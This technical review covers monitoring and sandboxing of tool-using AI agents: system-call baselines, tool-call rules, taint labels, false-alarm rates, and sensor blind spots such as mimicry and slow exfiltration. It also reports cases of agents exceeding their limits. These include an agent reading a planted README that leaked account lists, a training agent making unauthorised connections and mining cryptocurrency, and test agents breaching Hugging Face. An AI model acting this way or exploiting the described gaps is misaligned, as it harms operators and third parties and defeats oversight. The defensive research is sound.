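*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher error rate, with monitors flagging 29.3% of harmless runs. This doesn't prove that agents can't have baselines, because the monitors applied five fixed rules to recorded tool calls. The experiment involved neither system calls nor a learned baseline.

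Each rule requires some kind of permission before a risky action. The rule about destructive actions, for example, is

□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*)).

Here □ means "at all times" and ⧫ means "at some earlier point", so every destructive action must follow an approval of that action. Other rules cover payments, sending data out, disabling protections and changing settings.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a public test with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). In AgentDojo the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot reply later, so the recordings contain no approvals, and the rule "no payment without approval" in effect banned all payments. This helps explain why the monitors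 flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs but only 11.1% of travel runs. The paper describes the overall rate as "not a deployable operating point".

The payment rule did better with more context, when it flagged only payees that hadn't appeared in the account's records. It flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A system-call sensor couldn't apply this rule, because the payee's name is usually inside an encrypted request.

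The extra context also needs protection. One planted line that looked like an account record made the monitor accept the attacker's payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Changing the rule to accept only payees returned by a lookup the agent had actually made stopped this attack and left detection unchanged.

The following table converts the three published rates to the earlier example of 200 runs a day, all harmless.

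| System | What it judges | Harmless runs flagged or blocked | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two best models | Order and meaning of tool calls | About 3–8% | 7–15 |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Tool calls and the sources of their arguments | 4.9% | 10 |
| Kekatos and colleagues, five fixed rules | Types of tool call | 29.3% | 59 |

The tests used different tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. But even the profiles of narrow agents would interrupt about as many runs as the rule that kills the container whenever a new program runs. Such a profile is a good enough basis for refusing a single tool call or asking a person, but not for killing a container on its own.

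### Baselines of system calls

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) recorded 176 normal agent runs covering coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance, and built a STIDE profile for each kind of work using windows of six system calls. They tested the profiles, along with Falco, file checksums and several statistical methods, on 60 further normal runs and 55 attacks on the agent's memory, instructions or settings.

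They conclude that the detectors flag "a substantial part of legitimate activity", and that the more selective methods cover only some of the attacks. Fitting the statistical baselines to each kind of work separately helped only a little, which suggests that a coding agent needs more than a coding profile.

Even a perfect result in a test of this size couldn't justify automatic kills. With no false alarms in 60 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would again mean ten kills a day. The test also ran 20 tasks three times each, which is less informative than running 60 different tasks.

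Chen and colleagues explain why more training wouldn't fix the problem for some attacks. Many agents keep notes in a file such as `MEMORY.md` and read them at the start of later jobs. An agent may add the line "the user prefers metric units", or, after reading a malicious web page, "copy all reports to this address". In both cases the same process appends a short line to the same file. If π is the information that the monitor receives about an operation, *a* is the attack and *l* is the legitimate update, then

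π(*a*) = π(*l*),

and any rule that uses only this information must allow both or refuse both. The monitor would need something extra, such as the contents of the line or a record of what the agent had read beforehand. The argument applies only where the two really do look identical, and an attack may still give itself away by a later step.

The recordings by King and colleagues show a similar overlap across whole sessions. The median harmless session matched the median malicious one on the most informative kernel measurements, and differences appeared only in the top tenth of values. In both kinds of session, the agent had to start processes, search directories and contact outside services.

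Kernel data can still help in monitoring agents. A conventional classifier that used only counts and other summaries of system calls reached an AUROC of 0.75 on kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on. A language model fine-tuned on summaries of the same data reached 0.92. Both learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless sessions, so they are closer to ReSHID than to an allowlist. An operator also can't tell from an AUROC of 0.92 how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

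Changing the harness can make a detector less accurate even if the tasks stay the same. King and colleagues trained their detectors on sessions in Claude Code, which always wrote temporary files under `/tmp`. They tested the detectors on another model in a small harness of their own, which wrote nothing there in 57% of sessions. One detector's AUROC was only 0.66 on the new sessions, mainly because it had relied on the number of paths under `/tmp`. Operators should therefore treat a new harness like a new version of the application and record the baseline again.

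### Choosing a baseline by type of agent

An agent doesn't need a baseline for everything it does. A coding agent may use new programs every day but only five network destinations and one credential, and in that case the operator can baseline the destinations and the credential and leave the programs out. The choice can follow these steps:

1. List the agent's tools. If it can run shell commands or code that the model writes, assume that it can start any program the sandbox permits.
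2. Set the sandbox limits before learning anything. They should name the directories the agent may change, the hosts it may contact and the credentials it may read.
3. Record several hundred runs without enforcement and calculate *f* / *n* separately for programs, destinations, credentials and tools.
4. Multiply each result by the number of runs a day and compare the total with the alarm budget. Baseline only the kinds of behaviour that fit.
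5. Start with alerts, then refuse single operations. Reserve kills for actions that no legitimate task requires.

The coding agent's ten new programs alone exceed a limit of eight false alarms a day. If the agent installs packages through an internal server, most new hosts no longer appear in its network record, and *f* / *n* for destinations might be 0.002, or one alarm every two or three days, which an analyst can manage. The package server should log what the agent downloads, because the agent's connections no longer show it.

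| Type of agent | Learned baseline | Fixed limits | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow service agent without a shell | Programs, files, destinations, credentials and tool calls, for each Deployment | No new programs, no package installation | Refuse unlisted connections; kill if a shell or unknown program starts |
| Data analysis agent that runs its own code | Destinations, data sources, credentials and volume of data read | Fixed image, no package installation | Refuse access outside the limits; hold unusually large reads for approval |
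| General coding agent | Destinations and credentials, if they pass step 4 | Writable workspace, package server, short list of hosts | Refuse access outside the limits; don't kill for novelty |
| Operations agent that manages a cluster | Kubernetes requests made under the agent's identity | Permitted actions and namespaces | Refuse forbidden requests; withdraw the agent's credentials after a confirmed alarm |

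For the operations agent, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes an alert when the agent's identity makes a new kind of request, acts in a new part of the cluster or makes requests at an abnormal rate. It proposes killing a process only when it crosses a fixed limit. In its example, Tetragon terminates a process that tries to open a Kubernetes access token in a sandbox that shouldn't contain one. Harmless work should never need that file, so the rule is valid from the agent's first run.

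Operators can also make an agent easier to baseline by dividing its work. One Deployment could update libraries, another could repair tests and a third could answer questions about the code without being able to change it. Each would have its own credentials and a narrower profile. This is somewhat less convenient, and the division lasts only as long as the tools stay separate. If someone gives the question-answering agent a shell to save time, it then belongs in the coding agent's row, and its old profile should no longer trigger kills.

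## Connecting kernel events to the agent's task

A coding agent that is deploying a website may have to read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's command-line tools keep a developer's cloud keys. An agent that is correcting a spelling mistake on the home page has no reason to read it. If both agents do, they make the same system calls, `openat` with the same path, then `read` and `close`, so a better baseline or threshold can't separate them. Chen and colleagues made the same argument about legitimate and malicious notes in an agent's memory file. The monitor needs information from outside the kernel about the agent's task.

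That information exists in several places. The user's request and the model's replies travel between the harness and the model provider, and the harness handles every tool call. Many software projects also keep instructions for agents in a file named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`.

### One action in two records

Falco's developers have built an experimental tool, Prempti, that applies Falco's rules to tool calls. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, dates the tool's introduction to 12 May 2026. Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti* that it works with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and needs neither administrator privileges nor a kernel module. Before Claude Code runs a tool call, a hook sends the call to Falco, which checks it against the rules and returns a verdict. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and "ask" leaves the choice to the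 user.

Prempti receives only what the agent declares. In this invented example, an agent compiles a small C program and runs it on a machine that also has a kernel sensor:

| Step | Prempti's record | Kernel sensor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | Tool `Bash`, command `gcc main.c -o main`, directory `/workspace` | `execve` of gcc, the assembler and the linker; `openat` of `main.c` and dozens of header files; a new file, `/workspace/main` |
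| Run | Tool `Bash`, command `./main` | `execve` of `/workspace/main`; `openat` of `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`; `connect` to 203.0.113.20, port 443 |

Prempti's record is short and readable, but it doesn't show what a program does once it starts running. Grasso acknowledges this limit and recommends Falco's kernel sensor for anyone who needs to know what the compiled program did. The kernel sensor's record includes the credentials file and the outside connection, though an analyst has to find them among hundreds of routine events. An operator who runs both tools still has to match their records by process and time. Neither record in the table contains the user's request, so neither shows whether the program had a legitimate reason to read the keys.

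Rules that match the text of a command can also flag harmless commands. Grasso's example rule searches for `| sh` and is meant to stop an agent from feeding downloaded text straight into a shell. But it also matches `| sha256sum`, which only computes a checksum. A kernel sensor avoids this error because it records which program started.

Prempti's default rules deny every tool call that reads `~/.aws/`, which is right for the spelling fix but wrong for the deployment. The operator can change the verdict to "ask" so that the user supplies the missing context. This works as long as the questions are rare enough that people still read them.

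### Joining model traffic to kernel events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the context from the conversation between the agent and its model. The harness encrypts this conversation before it reaches the kernel, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL, where the text is readable. Other eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent and its descendant processes.

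A program outside the kernel then uses three clues to link each model reply to the events it caused:

- the process that acted descends from the agent
- the event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- the reply and the system call contain the same file name, web address or command

If the model replies with `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and a descendant of the agent opens that file 50 milliseconds later, all three clues link the two events. AgentSight sends the linked events to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns an explanation and a confidence score. The trace also contains the user's request, so this model can flag file access that the task doesn't require, such as reading cloud keys when the user asked for a spelling fix.

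The clues are weaker when the reply contains only `./main`, because the path of the credentials file then appears in the kernel event but not in the reply. If the program also waits a minute before opening the file, the event falls outside the time window. The monitor is left with process ancestry, which doesn't show which of the agent's many replies was responsible. *AgentLoupe* (2026) criticises this kind of matching after the fact. Its system creates a label inside the kernel when it captures a prompt, and the label then travels with the resources the agent touches.

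Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a C project whose README sent it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded with high confidence that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and the trace showed that they delayed each other by locking files.

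These demonstrations show that the method can work, but they don't include the number of harmless runs that the second model wrongly classified as attacks, which is the figure an operator needs most. The second model also works asynchronously, so the list of accounts may have left the machine before the model classifies the run. Its prompt can include text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to mislead it too.

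AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4% while the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% while it wrote code and 0.4% while it compiled a project. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model whose speed varies, so chance may account for part of these small differences.

### Marking the files an agent writes

Ancestry also fails when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. A nightly job might run a script that the agent changed in the afternoon, for example, and the job's processes don't descend from the agent. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this by attaching a mark to the agent's processes and letting it spread by four rules:

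1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it starts a different program.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Tens of seconds after the agent had finished, an independent monitoring script read the file. Agent-Warden connected this read to the agent. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, had no record of the read because nobody had added reporting to the monitoring script.

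Cui and colleagues repeated the scenario 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two kinds of processor, and all 120 runs produced the expected chain. The repetitions show that the mechanism is reliable, but every run used the same script, so they don't show how well it works when an agent does varied work. The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

Marks can spread too far. The fourth rule marks a parent even if it never used the child's output. If the original parent has already exited, the child's new parent may be systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Every service that systemd started afterwards would then inherit the mark under the first rule. Marks on files can also disappear, because Linux discards its in-memory records of files, along with Agent-Warden's marks, when memory runs short.

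Investigators can use Agent-Warden to find out whether the agent was involved in a change, but not whether the change was part of the agent's task. Agent-Warden also doesn't block any actions.

### Limits that a person confirms before the task

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a second system from largely the same team, adds enforcement. It starts from a list of assets, such as files and directories, that the operator wants to protect. For each new task, a language model proposes one of three settings for every asset: "allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no_egress" lets the task read the asset but then cuts the task off from the network.

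A person then confirms or changes every setting. The program that launches the task creates the task's first process but holds it until the limits are in the kernel. If anything goes wrong during this preparation, the process never starts. This prevents the process from acting before the limits apply, which can happen in systems that apply limits to a process that is already running.

The network restriction spreads in much the same way as Agent-Warden's marks. Let *E*(*P*) be 1 if process *P* may not use the network and 0 if it may. When *P* reads a file or receives data from a pipe *O*, the kernel sets

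*E*(*P*) ← *E*(*P*) ∨ *E*(*O*),

where ∨ means "or". This can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so the agent can't lift the restriction by passing the data through another program. The kernel, using LSM hooks, checks *E*(*P*) when a process creates a network endpoint, when it connects and when it sends. The last check covers connections that were already open when the process read the file.

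For the spelling fix, the person would set the credentials file to "deny". For the deployment, "no_egress" would let the agent read the keys but stop it from contacting the cloud provider, so the deployment would fail. ContractWarden has no setting that permits only certain destinations, so the person would have to use "allow", which provides no protection. The three settings suit data that should stay on the machine, such as a customer database, better than keys used over the network.

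Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 properties of their own design, and all 570 runs met the criteria they had set in advance. On workloads that only read files, ContractWarden increased running time by about 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. The physical machine was much faster, so the same extra work took up a larger share of the time. The tests did not include realistic agent tasks or examine how well people choose the settings.

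### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Some instructions concern the order of actions, such as running the tests before committing a change (recording it in the project's history). *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such instructions are. It divided instruction files from 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do.

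| What a monitor must check | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or communication | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| Contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One operation | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several operations in order, or the flow of data | 16% | Test before committing |

ActPlane handles the last two rows, which make up 45% of the policies. Ordinary source-code checkers are better suited to rules about file contents.

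Few instructions are precise enough to enforce as they stand. A kernel monitor cannot enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone supplies the command that runs it. Of the policies that concern files or other system activity, 64% needed such knowledge of the project, and 9% depended on the current request, such as a rule against updating libraries without approval. The information missing from the projects' own rules was therefore much more often about the project than about the purpose of the task, which decides the case of the credentials file.

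ActPlane has a coding agent write the missing details into a short rule, because the agent has already read the project. A rule for a Python project might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule tests-first:
  block exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Tests have not passed since the last edit."
```

Suppose the agent edits `app.py` and runs the tests with `pytest`, which exits with code 0 (success). The agent may now commit. If it edits the file again, the earlier success no longer counts, and the kernel blocks the commit until the tests pass again. The rule also applies if the agent puts the commit command in a script and runs it later, because the kernel still receives a request to start `git`.

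ActPlane enforces rules about data by attaching labels to files, processes and network endpoints. A process that reads the credentials file acquires the file's label, and a rule can then refuse any connection from a process with that label. Rules can also list permitted destinations, so one could let a deployment agent read the credentials file and then contact only the cloud provider. ContractWarden can't express such a rule.

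An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, so ActPlane doesn't let it remove or weaken the rules loaded before it starts. The agent can only add restrictions for itself and its helpers. Zheng and colleagues claim protection against a malicious agent only for the preloaded rules, and treat the added restrictions as help for an agent that is trying to comply.

ActPlane was tested with the fixed rules on 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office and personal-assistant work. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes inside another service, none of which its hooks cover.

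The benchmark made writing the rules fairly easy. Each task is a request that requires an unsafe action, such as copying credentials to an outside server, and the coding agent wrote the rules from that request. In an attack through a web page, the request is harmless and the dangerous instruction arrives later, so the agent would have to anticipate it when writing the rules. The 74% is good evidence that the kernel can enforce such rules once they exist.

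With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. The highest slowdown was 8.4%, with 100 rules. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 137% to 179% for ActPlane on their own physical machine, but their workload only opened, read and closed files. The slowdown should be much closer to the lower figures for an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply, but may not be for a server that compiles software all day.

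### Explaining a refusal to the agent

An agent can't tell from an error such as "operation not permitted" whether it lacks a privilege, has mistyped a path or has broken a rule. ActPlane therefore sends the `because` text back through the harness, and the model reads it before choosing its next action.

To measure how much this helps, Zheng and colleagues took 38 project rules and had a coding agent generate five recordings for each, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. They replayed each recording, let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge whether the agent ended up complying.

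| 114 recordings that broke a rule | Error only | Error and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 86 | 88 |
| Agent then complied | 27 | 86 |

The agent complied after 98% of the detected violations when it received the explanation, compared with 31% when it received only the error. The kernel detected almost the same number of violations either way, so nearly all the improvement came from telling the agent what was wrong. This is a strong result for such a simple measure, and a second model gave a similar overall score.

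The agents in this test had no reason to resist, but an agent following planted instructions could use a detailed explanation to learn which rule is blocking it. For a rule about testing or formatting, the message should give the exact next step. For a refusal that protects credentials, it's safer to tell the agent that the task doesn't permit access and that it should ask the user.

Explanations can also worsen the effects of a bad rule. Of the 76 recordings that followed the rules, the error-only version wrongly interfered with 1 and the full version with 18. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of those 18 mistakes to rules that were too broad, but don't explain why the error-only version made so few. Perhaps an agent changes correct work when it reads a confident but mistaken explanation, but carries on after an unexplained error.

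### Trying a command before its effects become permanent

Blocking a command partway through can leave its work half-finished. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running every command in a disposable environment first. Changes to files go into a temporary layer over the real file system, and outgoing requests wait at a proxy. Tether then checks what the command did against a policy. If the policy permits all of it, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests; otherwise it discards them.

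To make the check manageable, Tether translates system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. Each file has a label, and the labels have an order:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret.

A simple rule might allow an agent to upload file *f* only if σ(*f*) ≤ Public, where σ(*f*) is the file's current label. In one of Sistla and colleagues' examples, an agent may send status reports to GitHub but must keep a list of the company's servers private.

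| Command | Action that Tether infers | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` sends the report to GitHub | Upload | Public | Allow |
| `cp` copies the server list over the report | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
| The same `curl` command | Upload | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical and make the same kinds of system call, so only the history distinguishes them. The label moves with each copy, so the rule still works if the agent passes the list through several temporary files. If a command prints a sensitive file to the terminal, the text reaches the model, so Tether also gives the agent the Sensitive label and applies it to whatever the agent writes afterwards.

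Tether infers a copy when a process reads one file and then writes another, without comparing their contents. If a script reads the server list to count its lines and then writes "42" to a report, Tether therefore labels the report Sensitive. It is designed to accept some false alarms rather than miss data that has changed form.

The policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that no sequence of permitted actions can send Secret data beyond the local network. The proof covers the 11 kinds of action but not the translation from system calls. If the translation missed a copy, the label would be wrong and the proof wouldn't protect the data. So the researchers tested the translation on randomly generated chains of commands and fixed the gaps they found.

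Tether records system calls with strace, which uses ptrace and slowed the experiments considerably. Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with eBPF. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes skipping the trial run by using the agent's intent to work out an allowlist of what a tool should need, then loading it into the kernel before the tool starts.

### Whether context reduces false alarms

The credentials file example shows that context is necessary. Only some of the studies measured anything relevant to whether existing systems use context well enough to reduce false alarms.

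| System | Source of the task's limits | Test | Harmless work interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Second language model's judgement | Developers' three cases | Not measured |
| ContractWarden | A person's choice from a model's proposal | Developers' 19 properties | Not measured |
| ActPlane, project rules | Coding agent that read the project | Developers' 190 recordings | 24% of recordings that followed the rules |
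| ActPlane, safety rules | Coding agent that read the request | OpenAgentSafety | 16% of tasks that were already safe |
| Tether | Developers' policy, with labels for each task | Two outside benchmarks | 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs |

ActPlane's 24% rate comes from recordings that its developers deliberately made difficult by including permitted actions that resembled violations. Three systems that judge tool calls interrupted 32% to 37% of the same recordings. ActPlane did better, but a monitor that interferes with one in four of the hard cases still needs better rules. The 16% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because every task asked for something unsafe and the agent didn't do it.

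Tether's rate of 4.7% is the most useful, since it comes from realistic software and system administration tasks that other researchers had designed. At that rate, Tether would interrupt about nine of 200 runs a day. That is close to the ten kills a day in the previous section's example, but a mistake by Tether discards one command instead of ending the whole run. The figure is optimistic because it covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and because the developers had refined the policy on recordings from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much harmless work.

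In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent changed a protected file that the task hadn't mentioned, often because installing a package adds a user account. Seven involved hosts that nobody had listed. In the other 17, a broad search with `grep -r` opened every file in a directory tree, including secret files the agent wasn't looking for. Tether recorded that the agent had read secret data and blocked what it did next.

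A comparison in the same study gives the clearest evidence that context helps. Sistla and colleagues also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each action. With its default rules, Auto Mode wrongly blocked something in 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy and the lists of permitted resources for each task, that rate fell to 3.5%, which was lower than Tether's own. Its detection of attacks also fell, by about two percentage points. The runs and the reviewing model were the same, so the extra context probably explains most of the improvement.

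Somebody has to write the policy. A coding agent did this for about three cents a rule in Zheng and colleagues' study, but it can make rules too broad or too narrow. It also reads the project's instruction file, which outside contributors may be able to edit, so a person should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to the code. Having a person confirm everything is safer in principle, but it could take hours a day. If ContractWarden protected 14 assets and the company's agent did 200 tasks a day, somebody would have to make 2,800 decisions a day. At five seconds each, that would take nearly four hours, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long.

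A more practical approach is to write one policy for each kind of task, such as editing text, repairing code or deploying. Somebody reviews each policy once, and the user chooses the kind of task when starting the agent. The agent shouldn't choose, because planted instructions could cause it to classify a spelling fix as a deployment.

Tasks also change while the agent is working. After the spelling fix, the developer may write "good, now publish it", and the agent then needs the credentials file. The agent can't relax the fixed rules in ActPlane, and in ContractWarden a process that has lost network access doesn't regain it when somebody removes the rule. This strictness is useful because otherwise an attacker could get around the limits just by inventing a change of plan. The developer should therefore end the first task and start the deployment as a new one, with its own limits and fresh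 processes. In a long session without such breaks, labels accumulate and false alarms become more likely, as they did after the broad searches in Tether's tests.

Operators can test the value of task context on their own agents with pairs of runs in which the agent executes the same command, once for a task that needs it and once for a task that doesn't. A monitor that has only the system calls must classify both runs the same way, so it gets exactly half of the runs right, and any higher score comes from the context. Whoever writes the task policies should finish them before seeing the pairs, or the policies will fit the test better than the agent's work.

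## Blind spots and evasion, with and without an AI agent

Even a well-written task policy applies only to the activity that the sensor records. Some harmful activity looks like normal work in the record, and some is missing from it. An intruder who controls the host can also falsify the record. These gaps affect ordinary containers as well as agents, and operators can test for most of them with harmless actions.

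### Harm that looks like normal work

No profile can stop an intruder in the thumbnail service's python3 process from copying customers' photographs, because the service needs the same system calls to show them to visitors. To test for this, the operator can store a decoy photograph that no page links to, request it through the service and check whether anyone receives an alert. The decoy is worth keeping permanently, because no visitor has a reason to request it. Most of the fix belongs in the application, which can check who is logged in and refuse to send that person other people's photographs.

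An intruder can also make harmful activity resemble the baseline, which researchers call mimicry. Mimicry can work because each detector scores only some properties of a call. STIDE, for example, does not check file names. To find such omissions without running an attack, operators can copy a recording of normal activity, change one property in the copy, such as the file names, the destinations or the parent program, and score both versions. If the scores are equal, the detector does not score that property and another control has to cover it. A more detailed model is harder to imitate but needs more memory and processing time, and it may raise more false alarms after an update, as CHIDS did. Fixed limits on files and destinations avoid this trade-off because they apply no matter how normal the rest of the activity looks.

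Activity spread over time can stay below the alert threshold in every time window, which is how ReplicaWatcher missed most single attempts to read forbidden files. If a monitor raises an alert when a container sends more than 100 MB in a minute, a container can send 99 MB every minute, or about 143 GB a day, without triggering it. The operator can test for this by spreading the same harmless actions over a minute, an hour and a day, and noting when the alerts stop. Daily and weekly totals catch slower activity, but they raise the alarm later.

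### Events that the sensor misses or misreads

Linux often provides several interfaces for the same operation, and a sensor may not cover all of them. After each kernel or sensor update, the operator can run a test program that creates a temporary file through every interface the kernel offers for creating files, and check that each attempt produces an event. If one doesn't, the operator can use seccomp to block that interface in containers that don't need it, which is usually quicker than waiting for a new sensor version.

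The operator can find file names that a program changed after the sensor read them by recording the same operations at an LSM hook and comparing the names. The names should be full paths with links resolved, or many of the differences will be harmless. Any rule that refuses access to a file should run at the hook.

A full buffer loses events, and a network fault between the sensor and the log store can lose them too. To test the whole route, the operator can start a harmless program 1,000 times during a heavy software build, with a different number on the command line each time, and look for missing numbers in the central log. In normal use, every host can run the same program once a minute, and another machine should raise an alert when those events stop arriving.

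### Interference with the sensor and the kernel

Anyone with administrator privileges on the host can stop the sensor, change its rules or redirect its output. In a test cluster, the operator can stop the sensor and measure how long it takes for someone to receive an alert. The operator should also try to read and change the sensor's settings from inside the container, using the workload's identity. If any attempt succeeds, the operator should remove the permission that allowed it.

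Compromise of the shared kernel is worse, because the sensor may keep running and send false events. No test on the host can rule this out, because the test relies on the same kernel. Operators can rehearse for such a compromise by assuming that everything a host recorded on a certain day is worthless, then trying to reconstruct the day from firewall logs, the cloud provider's records and the logs of services that the containers contacted. If they can't reconstruct enough, the workload needs its own kernel in a small virtual machine, or gVisor between it and the host.

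### What changes with an agent

An agent can write a program and run it seconds later, so a list of known attack tools will not contain it. If the program is a Python script, the kernel's record of program starts shows only python3 and the script's name. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, that install third-party skills or modify their own code. The workload can therefore change without a new release, so the operator may have no release to match with an alarm.

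A refusal often leads an agent to try something else. If each alternative has a probability *q* of falling into a gap, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

If *q* is 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 30 independent attempts have a 45% chance of finding at least one gap. Real attempts are not independent, since many will be blocked by the same firewall. Still, a gap that an ordinary program would never reach becomes more serious when the workload keeps trying other ways to finish its task.

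Operators can measure how an agent responds to a block by giving it a harmless task that needs a blocked test server and recording everything it tries. It helps if the instructions allow the agent to report that it can't finish. The harness can also pause the task after, say, three different refusals and ask the user how to proceed.

None of this requires an attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for agents that write and run software. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations returned at irregular intervals in several runs, so the team compared the alert times with other records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes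 in which the agent called tools and ran code. In one case the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The task instructions didn't ask for any of this, and the agent didn't need it to complete the tasks.

A network control raised these alerts, and the paper mentions no system-call baseline. The model's logs contain the tool calls that started the traffic, which is much better evidence than matching times alone. However, the paper gives no count of the episodes and doesn't test its explanation that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. A deployed agent is no longer learning this way, so the case can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

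### Which monitoring noticed the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of what they noticed.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the alert | What it noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
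| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, after an internal package server failed | Responders found an unauthorised user and other changes on the server | OpenAI took the server offline; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Related signs of an intrusion in its security data | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests linked to the package server | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

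An internal team at OpenAI had also observed an agent using forbidden internet access around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. During that delay, at 15:59, agents gained control of the kernel on one of OpenAI's hosts. A faster response to the alert might have prevented this, but a better detector would have done little to shorten the delay. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

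Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separates important signals from routine activity in the company's security data, and combining those signals revealed the intrusion. Investigators later ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the intrusion. Neither account includes the system's false positive rate.

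The published descriptions don't attribute any of these alerts to a learned baseline of system calls. OpenAI also claims that the monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it gives no false alarm rate.

### Assuming the worst about the agent

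*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system designed on the assumption that AI agents can carry out sophisticated attacks "against any security mechanisms" and "will eventually be lured to become malicious" by text they find online.

ClawLess therefore never depends on the agent's cooperation. It runs the agent on gVisor and puts any script that the agent downloads in a second, stricter sandbox. For each file, process or connection *e*, the permissions must satisfy

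*P*(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Agent) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Monitor),

so a script can never do more than the agent, or the agent more than the monitor. A permission called "Visible" lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it. Rules can also depend on earlier actions, for example by forbidding outgoing data once the agent has read a sensitive file. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, verifies that the configuration satisfies the rules, and a compiler translates them into checks on system calls.

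Taken literally, the assumption of capability means that an agent can break any mechanism, including gVisor, which would defeat ClawLess too. Lu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the software and hardware they rely on have no vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists. They count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years and one in gVisor. This is weak evidence that gVisor is more secure, because Docker has far more users looking for flaws, and Docker's flaws are separate from those of the Linux kernel that its containers share.

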